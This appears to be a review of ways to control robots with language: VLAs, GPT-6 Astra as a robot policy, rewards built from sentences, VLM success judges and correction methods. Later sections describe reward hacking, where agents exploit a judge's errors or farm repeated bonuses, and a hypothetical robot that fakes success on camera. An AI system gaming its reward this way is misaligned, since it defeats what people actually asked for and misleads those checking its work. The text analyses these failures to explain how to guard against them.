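VLAs differ in how they represent an action. RT-2 represents actions as tokens, the units from which a language model builds text, so it has to divide each direction of movement into steps. With 256 steps across a range of 10 cm, for instance, each step would be about 0.4 mm. OpenVLA is an openly released model with seven billion parameters, trained on demonstrations from various robots.

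π0 passes the output of a vision-language model to a second network that produces continuous numbers, using a method called flow matching. In training, developers mix a recorded action *a* with random noise *ε*:

x = (1 − u) · ε + u · a

The fraction *u* lies between 0 and 1. The network receives *x*, *u*, the image and the instruction, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. If the noise is 5 cm and the recorded movement is 2 cm, the correct prediction is −3 cm. To act, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it has a movement. The network's successor, π0.5, was trained on a broader mix of robot and non-robot data to make it more reliable in unfamiliar places.

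When a vision-language-action model (VLA) works alone, the words "behind the kettle" affect the arm only through the network's weights. The person has nothing to read before the arm moves and can change only the instruction, which some VLAs largely ignore. The robot's success also depends heavily on its training data. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) tested the VLA π0.5 on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts at simple tasks from its training, 3 of 25 at multi-step tasks from its training, and 1 of 25 at new multi-step tasks.

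Hi Robot puts a planner above the VLA. As Zhou, Hou and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model interprets a complex request and the user's feedback, and a VLA carries out the resulting commands. For the corrected mug request, the commands might be "pick up the blue mug" and "place it on the lower shelf". The person can again read the steps, as in SayCan, and the planner can word them freely. The VLA must still have learned how "lower" should affect its movements.

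In some two-level designs, people can't read what one level passes to the other. Zhang and colleagues contrast Hi Robot with Helix, a system from the robotics company Figure AI, in which the slower model passes a vector to a policy that runs 200 times a second. A person can't tell from that vector whether the robot is about to take the blue mug.

### Letting a general model choose each movement

In the designs described so far, engineers write or train the part that produces the movement. Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, to test whether a general-purpose model could produce the movement with its weights unchanged.

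At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the positions of both hands and a record of the text so far. It outputs targets for any of 14 values, which cover the position, orientation and gripper opening of each arm, and adds a note explaining the move. For the mug, the output might set the height of the right hand to 0.95 m with the note "Lowering the hand towards the blue mug". Software with no learned component rejects targets that are out of reach and converts the others into joint movements. On the next turn, the model also receives the distance between the hand and its target. The model has at most 100 turns.

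GPT-6 Astra made 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in all. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, and 6.91% for π0.5. The tools alone can't account for Astra's result, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a success rate of only 0.88% with the same tools, and DeepSeek-Flash had 1.92% in a smaller test of ten attempts per task.

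| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, or defined by words or pictures | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was understanding the request. It stacked blocks as described in words in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy exceeded 2.7%, and it picked up a named object in 84% of attempts. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did 59.3% of the time. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at a tower-building task, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one recorded failure it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, Astra could choose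 the correct tile but still failed all 50 attempts. For the mug request, these results suggest that the robot would usually pick the right mug but might hit the kettle on the way.

Astra's lead over the trained policies is less secure than the ranking suggests. Unlike those policies, Astra received a description of each task and how it would be scored, and Zhang and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed. Some of Astra's failures may be due to the tool, which moves a hand from one pose to another and is poorly suited to tasks that need continuous contact.

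Astra can correct itself to some extent. The researchers chose eight pick-up scenes that it had solved and then interfered with the robot. Astra succeeded in six of the eight with the camera images mirrored, and in three when every movement missed its target by about 10 cm on average. In another test, with the coordinates reversed, it wrote that it had confused forward and back, then moved the other way.

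If the robot waits before moving, a non-expert could read each note and reword the request. But the arm moves according to the numbers, and a note can describe them wrongly. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested Astra on a task that required the robot to press a button at the right moment. In 12 failed attempts, Astra described its last move as getting into position, but the height it chose was low enough for the fingertips to press the button. Someone who read only the notes would probably have approved all 12 moves.

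### Why the scores differ so much

That button task belongs to RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as tracking a cube after a container has covered it. Jedlicki and colleagues report that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%. Human players had earlier scored 90.5%, but they chose from a menu of skills that the simulator carried out for them. The highest-scoring trained system on the leaderboard had 60.8%.

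The Galbot Team compared Astra alone with a hybrid in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted, changed or replaced them. The table combines these results with those of Zhang and colleagues and of Jedlicki and colleagues.

| Simulated test | Astra alone | Astra with a trained policy | Trained policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, all 42 tasks | 22% | not tested | 19% (DM0.5) |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 26% | 48% | 16% (π0.5) |
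| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks | 33% | 39% | 23% (π0.5) |
| RoboMME, 16 tasks | 92% | 79% | 61% (PonderPounce-9B) |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 98% | 92% | 36% (π0.5) |

Much of the variation comes from the tasks. In most RoboLab tasks, a single arm picks up a described object and puts it somewhere. RoboMME is hard because of what the robot has to remember, though many of the movements are simple. RoboDojo includes folding clothes, inserting tubes and using both arms together. The mug request is closer to RoboLab if the mug stands in the open, and closer to RoboDojo if the robot has to reach into a narrow gap behind the kettle.

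The interface also matters. Jedlicki and colleagues kept the entire attempt in the model's context, while Zhang and colleagues kept images from only the last two turns. Jedlicki and colleagues also supplied the camera's position and optical properties, which help a model convert a place in the image into a place in the room. On four other tasks, Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that such camera data raised Astra's success rate from 47.5% to 60%, and that a depth map raised it to 67.5%. The RoboMME prompt also defined "left" and "right" as the robot's own left and right, which the task instructions do not specify. The researchers developed their set-up on the test episodes, so the 92.1% figure may be somewhat too high.

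How well Astra moved a robot depended heavily on what it had to specify. The Galbot Team found that when Astra controlled a simulated robot through steps of 25 cm and turns of 30 degrees, it followed English route descriptions to the goal in 46 of 50 attempts. When it had to make a humanoid robot walk by specifying 1,625 numbers for each half-second of movement, it failed all five attempts, even though the system supplied guidance on the route. With a trained controller coordinating the body, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at six humanoid tasks, which included picking things up and passing a carton from one hand to the other.

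A trained policy helps most on tasks it has learned. In the RoboDojo comparison, π0.5 had trained on the test tasks, and the hybrid beat Astra alone by 48% to 26%. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement steps, and Astra supplied the rest. The version of π0.5 used for RoboLab had not trained on the test tasks, and its proposals did not help. RoboCasa365 included both kinds of task. On multi-step tasks that π0.5 had trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 28% of attempts and Astra alone in 16%. On multi-step tasks that were new to π0.5, the hybrid succeeded in 36% and Astra alone in 56%. These groups contain only 25 attempts each, but the pattern fits the other two tests.

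RoboMME also has its own criteria for completing a task. In 23 of the 63 failures, Astra had to push a cube to a target, stated the task correctly and declared it finished, but left the gripper closed. The simulator required the gripper to be open at the end.

### Does an example help?

Someone who can't program can still give such a model an example of the task, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration of the same RoboDojo task in a different layout. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written account of the movement.

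Zhou, Hou and colleagues found the opposite on five household tasks from another benchmark. Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts without an example. Adding frames from a video made no difference, but written step-by-step instructions raised the figure to 78%, and a combination of frames, text and recorded movements raised it to 86%. This may be because a description of the procedure carries over to a new layout better than a description of a path through the old one, though neither study tested this. If so, this would suit non-experts, who can write "tilt the cup, don't reach inside" more easily than they can record an arm's movements. In this experiment, however, the written steps came from expert demonstrations.

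With demonstrations in the prompt, Zhou, Hou and colleagues measured a score of 26.92% on all 42 RoboDojo tasks. They also supplied camera data and used a higher reasoning setting than Zhang and colleagues, so the demonstrations may not explain the higher score.

### Results on real robots

Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on real robot arms but stopped after it repeatedly moved them unsafely and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. One of the 33 attempts they kept succeeded fully, but those attempts are not a representative sample.

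Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested Astra on a different robot, with five attempts at each of five tasks. It succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without an example and 20 of 25 with one. It moved a block to a plate every time. Swapping fruit and vegetables on a shelf, which is closer to the mug request, worked once in five attempts without an example and three times with one. In one failure, the robot knocked over the shelf. The controller checked joint limits, but this doesn't prevent collisions, so a person still needs a way to stop the arm even when the plan looks sensible.

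### Cost and delay

A RoboMME attempt cost $0.39 on average. Astra took 18.3 seconds per decision and made between nine and ten decisions per attempt, so the robot would have spent almost three minutes waiting. On RoboDojo, Zhou, Hou and colleagues measured an average of 28.43 minutes per attempt, more than ten times as long as the trained policies they timed took.

Adding a trained policy, π0.5, to Astra cut token use by slightly less than half in the ten-task RoboDojo comparison. Astra alone processed about 22.6 million tokens per attempt and the hybrid about 12.5 million, most of them earlier text and images that the system had stored for reuse. π0.5 produced most of the hybrid's movements, but Astra still had to review them. In the walking test, each decision took almost 40 seconds, so the 250 decisions that produced 30 seconds of movement took about 2 hours and 46 minutes of computation.

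The simulators paused while Astra worked, which a real kitchen can't do. If the person says "lower" while the mug is in the air, a model that takes 18 seconds per decision can't respond until its next turn. By then the mug may be on the wrong shelf. A VLA decides much faster, but that helps only if it has learned how to respond to "lower".

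## How can a sentence become a goal the agent learns to reach?

An agent that hasn't learned how to respond to "lower" can still learn by trial and error if it gets a reward, and that reward can come from the sentence itself. The person describes the result, such as "the mug is on the shelf", software turns the description into a test, and the agent practises until it passes. But the test still needs a way to detect whether the mug is on the shelf, and if the test is wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing.

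### Naming the result instead of the steps

MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (2014), mapped commands to reward functions in a simulated home with coloured rooms, chairs and bags. In their system, "take the yellow chair to the red room" becomes

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if blockInRoom(o, r) is true in s′, and 0 otherwise

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after action *a*. The program called any movable object a "block". Two further conditions, isYellow(o) and isRed(r), identify the chair and the room. A planner then works out the moves that lead to the reward.

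A list of moves, such as three steps forward and one to the left, would be useless if the chair stood somewhere else. The reward function would still apply because it doesn't specify a route. It can even apply to a different body. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, trained such a system on demonstrations and transferred it to a robot with different actions. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, report a similar advantage for neural networks that work from realistic images. The rewards their model learned carried over to new tasks and environments, while a policy trained directly on the commands performed poorly.

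The drawback is that the agent has to find its own way to the goal in each new place, by planning or practice. Testing only the end result also misses instructions about how to get there, such as "carry it upright".

The robot in the 2014 experiment started without knowing any words. Given a command, it calculated how likely each possible task was and began the most likely one, while a trainer rewarded or punished its moves. A punishment gave this robot more information than Connell's "Bad dog!" would have, because the robot had only a short list of possible tasks. Suppose the red room and the blue room are equally likely, and the robot makes a move that is right only for the red one. With the settings in the experiment, a trainer punishes a wrong move with probability 0.27 and, by mistake, a right one with probability 0.03. After one punishment, the probability of the blue room is

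0.27 / (0.27 + 0.03) = 90%

After seven training commands, the robot correctly interpreted all five test commands. One was "take the purple chair to the green room", although it had never moved a purple chair. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who left a study with novice users for later. Engineers had also supplied the two kinds of task and tests such as isYellow. The robot had to plan for every task it might be asked to do, which becomes impractical in a home with many rooms and objects.

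### Rewarding progress in StarCraft II

A planner needs to know what each action will do. An agent without that knowledge has to experiment, and if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may almost never reach it by chance. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that the agent can learn such a task. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues tested whether sentences could supply these rewards in the strategy game StarCraft II (*A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, 2019).

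The researchers used a mini-game called BuildMarines, which rewards the agent only when it produces a soldier, or marine. To do that, the agent first has to build supply depots and barracks. The researchers gave it five commands in order: "select a worker unit", "build a supply depot", "build the marine barracks", "click on the barracks" and "train a marine unit".

One network turns each command into a vector of 256 numbers, and another does the same for the state of the game, which includes the screen, the small map and the player's resources. Training places both kinds of vector in a shared embedding space by minimising

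L = (1/N) Σₙ (‖Xₛ − X_c‖ − y)² + λ‖θ‖²

*Xₛ* is the vector for the game state and *X_c* the vector for the command, so ‖Xₛ − X_c‖ is the distance between them. The label *y* is 0 if the state matches the command and 1 if it doesn't. A matching pair at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum, while a mismatched pair at the same distance adds 0.64. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs towards a distance of 1. The last term, with λ = 0.0025, keeps the network's weights *θ* small.

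During play, the agent keeps measuring the distance between the game state and its current command. When the distance falls below a threshold, the command counts as done, and the agent receives a bonus and moves on to the next command. A companion paper, *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019), set the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the two targets. At that setting, the networks classified 95.6% of the training examples correctly but only 80.4% of the test examples.

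The researchers trained each agent for 90 million steps.

| Source of extra reward | Marines per game, late in training |
|---|---|
| None | about 5 |
| Hand-coded detectors | over 30 |
| The five original commands | over 30 |
| Reworded commands | 25–30 |

The commands clearly helped, but so did the detectors, which had also produced the training data for the commands. Waytowich and colleagues had an agent play at random and wrote a detector for each command, a rule that picked out the game states that satisfied it. For "build a supply depot", the rule was an increase in the number of pixels that showed a depot. The full dataset had 150,000 examples, and they used 100,000 for training. A third of the dataset paired commands with states that matched them, a third paired commands with states that didn't, and the rest was game states that fitted none of the commands.

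An engineer had already worked out how to recognize each goal, and most of the benefit did not require language. The agent with commands learned more slowly at first but overtook the agent with detectors after about 70 million steps. Even this lead may not be due to the reward, because only the agent with commands received the command and state vectors as extra input.

Language let the agent cope with some new wordings. Waytowich and colleagues wrote these themselves and mostly changed a single word, such as "construct" for "build" or "choose" for "select". Even so, "choose a worker unit" landed in an ambiguous part of the embedding space, and the agent scored lower with the new commands than with the old ones. No non-experts took part, so the experiment gives little indication of how the agent would have responded to a player who said, for example, "we need room for more troops".

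### Earlier experiments with Atari games

The StarCraft II study extended a method that Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa had used for Montezuma's Revenge in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In this game, the player has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before scoring any points. A standard agent scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues' agent, which earned a bonus for each instruction it completed, scored 500 after 10 million frames and 3,500 after 60 million. In this study too, code written by the researchers had labeled the training images. Without language, an agent that earned bonuses for exploring had reached 6,600 after 100 million frames.

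In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) showed short clips of the same game to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked what instructions they would give a friend to play that way. Removing careless answers left 6,870 descriptions, including "ladder dwon and running this away". A network then learned to judge whether a description fitted the actions in a clip.

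On 15 tasks, agents with the language reward completed 60% more successful attempts on average in the same amount of training. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one. The network did poorly with "jump", probably because people use the word for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, which are three separate actions in the game. Its only information about the agent's behaviour was how often the agent used each action. It had no access to the screen, so it had some action grounding but no object grounding. For example, it could connect "left" to an action but couldn't detect whether the agent was moving towards the ladder.

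### Models that judge success

A vision-language model (VLM) can now judge from video whether a robot's attempt fulfils the instruction, so nobody has to write a detector for each command. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which plays video games, also learns from rewards given by a model.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, examined how accurate such judges are. They first compared types of reward in simulation. A robot learned faster when the judge rated its progress than when the judge gave only a yes or no, so they chose a scale from 1 to 5. They measured a judge's mean absolute error as

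MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where *r̂ᵢ* is the judge's score for attempt *i* and *rᵢ* is the correct score. If a judge gives a 4 and a 2 to two attempts that deserve a 5 and a 2, its error is 0.5. Robots that learned from more accurate judges also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83.

Lee and colleagues then tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robots. No model did well across all the tasks. The result is from January 2026, so it doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

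A judge also needs examples of failure, which are scarce because people mostly record robots doing things right. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. A recording of a robot putting a mug on a shelf can become a failed attempt to put it in the sink. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. Two fairly small models trained on this material came first and fourth among the 22. A real robot succeeded more often with rewards from one of these models than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than with rewards from people.

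Some judges need no special training. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probabilities a VLM assigns to possible answers, instead of the answer it writes. The researchers tested it on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts.

| Judge | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.965 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.939 |
| Robometer-4B, trained as a judge | 0.930 |
| GVL, an alternative method, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.728 |

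ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It measures ranking, so 0.965 doesn't mean that 96.5% of the verdicts are right. To give verdicts, the judge also needs a cut-off score, which affects how many failures it accepts. Good ranking also didn't produce a capable robot. On the task of placing a toy car in a box, the robot scored 2 out of 10 with ordinary imitation and 3 out of 10 when TOPReward set the weight of each example.

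In *VLAW* (2026), a small VLM accepted too many failures as successes when asked for a yes or no. *VLAW* therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures the model accepted on 40 hand-labeled attempts. A stricter cut-off will usually also reject some real successes. Developers are still releasing new judges, including the open model *RoboJev* (2026).

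This approach suits non-experts fairly well. They can state the goal in their own words and check the judge by watching some of the attempts it accepted, since they don't need to program to see whether a mug is on a shelf.

### Models that write reward code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, the best-known system that does this. Eureka gives a language model the code of a simulator and a description of the task, and the model writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on the candidates and gives the model a written summary of the training statistics. The model then revises the best candidates, and the cycle repeats.

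Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. An expert's reward can also be poor, so outperforming it doesn't show that Eureka's reward expressed the goal correctly. Text2Reward, a similar system, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. It can also revise its reward code in response to feedback from a person.

For the mug request, a model might write this code, in which the names are invented:

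```
reward = -distance(hand, mug)
if on(mug, shelf):
    reward = reward + 10
```

The first line encourages the robot to reach for the mug, and the other two reward it for the result. A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can evaluate `on(mug, shelf)` exactly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that such code needs a symbolic description of the environment, which an expert has to provide. In a real kitchen, the positions would have to come from cameras, and the robot would again have to find the right mug.

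Revisions are also slow. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that systems like Eureka need many full training runs, with thousands of policy updates after each call to the language model. Its own method avoids these runs by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after a single attempt, but it performs somewhat worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

A non-expert can describe the task to such a system and comment on the robot's behaviour, but probably couldn't find a mistake in the reward code. In the example above, the program doesn't check whether the mug is upright. The person would most likely discover this only after training, when the robot put the mug on its side.

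### When the judge accepts a failure

A judge that seems accurate can still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The judge then rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so about two-thirds of its rewards go to failures.

The robot learns from those rewards. If the judge tends to accept attempts in which the robot holds the mug in front of the shelf, so that the mug appears on camera to be on the shelf, the robot will do this more often. The share of failures that the judge accepts then rises above 10%, because training favours the failures that the judge mistakes for successes. A test on old recordings can't reveal this, since the robots in them weren't trained on this judge's rewards.

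Rejecting a real success is usually less harmful than accepting a failure. The robot misses a reward and learns more slowly, but the rewards it receives are still for the right result. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* by giving agents artificial rewards with one type of error or the other. Accepting failures lowered the agents' final scores more.

They also tested judges that compare an instruction with the agent's behaviour in a shared embedding space. In three demanding games and simulations, agents trained with these judges often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The judges gave high scores to agents that did only half of a two-part task, did both parts in the wrong order, or even did what the instruction told them not to do. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" can lie close together in the space because they share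 most of their words. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited such errors by repeating easy actions, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of attempting harder ones that required good timing.

Huang and colleagues improved learning with an all-or-nothing reward and a term that reduced the influence of unreliable signals, whereas Lee and colleagues got better results from graded rewards. The difference may be due to what the grades measured. Lee and colleagues trained their judge on correct progress scores, but a similarity score can be high without any progress. Newer VLMs, which process the video and the instruction together, may also handle word order and negation better than the older models Huang and colleagues tested, though *VLAW* found that they still accept some failures as successes.

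### Bonuses that outweigh the task

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can teach an agent the wrong behavior if the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 10 for putting the mug on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and a bonus of 3 each time it lifts the mug from the worktop. Every action takes one step, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts rewards this way, using a discount factor γ, which is 0.9 here.

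If the robot lifts the mug and puts it on the shelf, the total is

3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12

If it lifts the mug, puts it back on the worktop and repeats this forever, it collects the bonus on every second step:

3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

The robot does better by never putting the mug on the shelf.

Kaplan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They gave their agent a bonus for keeping the paddle under the ball. Early in training, it scored more than three times as much as an agent without the bonus, but by the end it scored less. They suggest this was partly because the strategy stops working well in later rounds, when the ball moves faster than the paddle can.

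Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to repeat a bonus. It assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let the potential be 3 when the mug is in the robot's hand and 0 otherwise. Lifting the mug adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Putting it down on either the worktop or the shelf subtracts 3. For the full task, the total is 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9. Each round of lifting the mug and putting it back down adds 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

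| Behaviour | Task reward only | With a bonus of 3 per lift | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the mug and put it on the shelf | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Lift and lower the mug forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The robot still gets an immediate reward for lifting the mug, which helps it learn the first step, but it loses that reward later. The totals in the last column match those in the first because each potential cancels out when the added rewards are summed. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted sum of the added rewards is always −Φ(s₀), where *s₀* is the starting state. Every behaviour from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the added rewards don't change which behaviour is best.

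Goyal and colleagues used this method in their Atari experiments. Their potential was the probability that the description fitted the agent's actions minus the probability that it didn't. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't guarantee faster learning. On one of their 15 tasks, the language reward slowed the agent down.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't help if the task reward itself is wrong. Suppose the robot can push the mug along the worktop until it appears from the camera to be on the shelf, and the judge accepts this too. If this takes one step and ends the attempt, the robot gets 10 immediately, compared with 9 for actually putting the mug on the shelf. Shaping changes neither total, so the robot still learns to push the mug.

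In StarCraft II and the Atari games, the game also rewarded the real goal, so the agent had some protection against a misread sentence. In a kitchen, the person's sentence may be the only source of reward. If the judge misreads it, no other training signal will show that the mug is in the wrong place, so the person has to notice and correct the mistake.

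## Can a person correct an agent by telling it what went wrong?

The person in the kitchen can usually see that the mug is in the wrong place and say so in a few words. Whether this helps depends on which part of the agent has to change and whether the correction can change it. Researchers have used corrections to change the cost that a planner minimises, the controls of a joystick, the instruction that a policy receives, a file of stored advice, and the list of things the robot takes into account. Each of these methods works for only some mistakes.

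### What a correction has to change

| What was wrong | Example | What has to change | How long the change should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | "No, the blue one" | The object or place the robot has chosen | This request |
| The plan | "Move the kettle out of the way first" | The choice or order of steps | This task and perhaps similar ones |
| The size or timing of a movement | "Go down a bit more before you let go" | The numbers sent to the arm | As long as the robot makes the same error |
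| A lasting preference | "Never carry drinks over my laptop" | What counts as good behaviour in every task | Until the person changes their mind |

"Lower" could belong in three of these rows. The person may want the robot to use a lower shelf, move its hand lower, or keep every mug within reach from now on. The robot has to work out which from the situation, or ask.

How far the robot has got also matters. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI model watched a robot and rewrote wrong instructions, but a correct instruction was often not enough once the robot had begun the wrong task, because the policy had never learned to start the new task from halfway through another one. Having the robot retrace its movements before it tried again raised success from 52% to 88% in a test where the original instruction named two objects the wrong way round. So if the kitchen robot is already holding the white mug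 when the person says "the blue one", it should probably put the white mug back first.

### Adding a cost to the plan

A motion planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, let a sentence add a term to that total:

C = C_task + C_base + C_language

C_task is typically the distance to the goal, and C_base penalises collisions and impossible joint angles. For C_language, a neural network takes the sentence, an overhead picture of the table and the position of the robot's hand. It produces a map that assigns a cost to every place.

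As an invented example, suppose a robot carrying a mug to a shelf takes the route with the lower penalty. The short route passes over a laptop and has a penalty of 5, while a detour has a penalty of 7. If the network responds to "stay away from the laptop" by adding 4 to the short route and nothing to the detour, the robot takes the detour. If the network adds only 1, the robot still carries the mug over the laptop, even though it has correctly identified the object to avoid.

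The network also produces a mask that marks where the new cost applies, and the system uses this mask to decide how long the correction lasts. If the mask covers the whole map, the system treats the sentence as a constraint, such as "go slower", and keeps it permanently. If the mask covers only a path, it treats the sentence as an intermediate goal. The planner then pursues that goal until it gets close, and returns to the original one.

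Intermediate goals are useful because planners get stuck. A planner that always reduces the straight-line distance to the goal can stop in front of a box instead of going around it. In simulated scenes with two objects, this planner failed 6.4% of the time. One correction solved 81% of those cases, and a second raised the total to 93%.

The system did less well when the sentence was the only information it had about where to go. "Faster" and "slower" always worked, and staying away from an object worked in 95% of cases. But the robot reached a place to the left of an object only 45% of the time, and a place behind one only 20% of the time. When the scene contained two objects of the same type, the network drew a path to each. The system is therefore reasonable for adjusting a route or adding a preference, but poor for correcting the target.

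### Changing what the joystick does

Some people with limited mobility control a robot arm with a joystick attached to their wheelchair. The joystick has two axes, but the arm's hand can move in three directions and turn in three more, so the person normally has to keep switching modes. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, used language to decide what the two axes should do at each moment:

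a = B · z

Here *z* holds the two joystick values, *a* holds the six values that move the hand, and *B* is a 6-by-2 matrix. A network computes *B* from the latest sentence and the current state, which includes the position of every object. After the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the hand towards the book and later towards the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the stick then tilts the hand. Pressing a button cancels the latest correction and restores the previous controls.

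Only some sentences depend on the objects in view for their meaning, so the language model GPT-3 sets a value α, between 0 and 1, that controls how much the network takes the current state into account. α is 0 for "tilt down a little bit" and 1 for the instruction about the book. This helps the system learn from 10 to 20 demonstrations, whereas fully autonomous methods need thousands.

Twelve people used the system on a real robot arm. They completed more tasks with it than with a version that accepted only one sentence per task or with a policy that worked on its own, and they found it more reliable and precise. The equation also makes the system safer, because *z* is zero when the person lets go of the stick, so the hand stops even if the robot has misunderstood the sentence.

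The drawback is that someone has to steer the whole time. The system also replaces each new sentence with the most similar one from its training data, which protects it against small changes in wording but limits what a person can usefully say.

### Overriding the instruction

A policy that accepts instructions already has an opening for corrections. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, placed one policy above another. The upper one looks at recent camera images and produces a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", and the lower one turns this into movements. When a person speaks, their sentence temporarily replaces the instruction from the upper policy:

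π(a | o, ℓ_user) while the person is correcting, π(a | o, ℓ_upper) otherwise

The robot can therefore respond mid-task to "move the sponge a little lower" or to a request for more sweets in the trail mix. It also saves each sentence with the images from that moment. Later, the researchers leave the lower policy unchanged and retrain the upper policy on these pairs and its original data, so that it learns to give the same instruction without prompting.

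Live corrections raised the robot's success rate from 15% to as much as 50% on three two-handed tasks: packing a bag, making trail mix and clearing sweets off a plate. After retraining, the robot succeeded up to 45% of the time with nobody correcting it, so it kept most of the improvement but still failed more than half the time.

A correction can work here only if the lower policy has learned the movement it calls for. So Shi and colleagues watched early versions of the robot, noted what they wished they could tell it, and recorded demonstrations of those adjustments. The operators described each movement aloud while making it and pressed one of two foot pedals to mark it as a new step or a correction. The researchers used these marks to remove the moments just before each correction from the training data, since a policy trained on them might learn to make the mistake as well as the recovery.

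*RT-H* (2024) uses a smaller vocabulary. Its model describes the next movement in words, such as "move arm left", and then works out the action from that description. A person can correct the model by typing a different description or pressing a shortcut key. Only the step from image to description needs retraining, because the model can already carry out the corrected description. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed set of spatial movements rules out a correction such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider".

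People also phrase corrections in ways a policy has not encountered. *RoboThink* used an AI model to turn indirect requests into plain commands, such as changing "The stove needs to be on now" to "turn on the stove". On a test of reworded instructions, the success rate was 73% with this method and 57% when the model gave feedback only about the robot's motion.

### Keeping the advice in a file

A language model that controls a robot by writing programs can store a correction as text. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called ARCHITECT, in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program and the robot runs it. If the robot fails, a person explains what went wrong. The model compares the explanation with a record of what each line of the program did, rewrites the program, and saves the lesson as a skill file. It reads all its skill files before writing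 the next program.

In one case, a person told the model to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and not to let go too high up. From this the model wrote a page of instructions for putting any held object on any surface. The hand should descend by up to 25 cm, stop when it detects a force of 5 newtons, and only then open. The person had not mentioned a distance or a force. The page also includes sample code, a note on when to use it, and a warning never to finish the task with the object still in the gripper.

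Six people took part in a study with two tasks: standing a cup upright on a table and then a pasta box upright on a shelf. With an empty library, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills from each participant's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three participants didn't have to correct it. Chen and colleagues also tested the second task without corrections. The robot succeeded for four participants with the skill files and for none without them.

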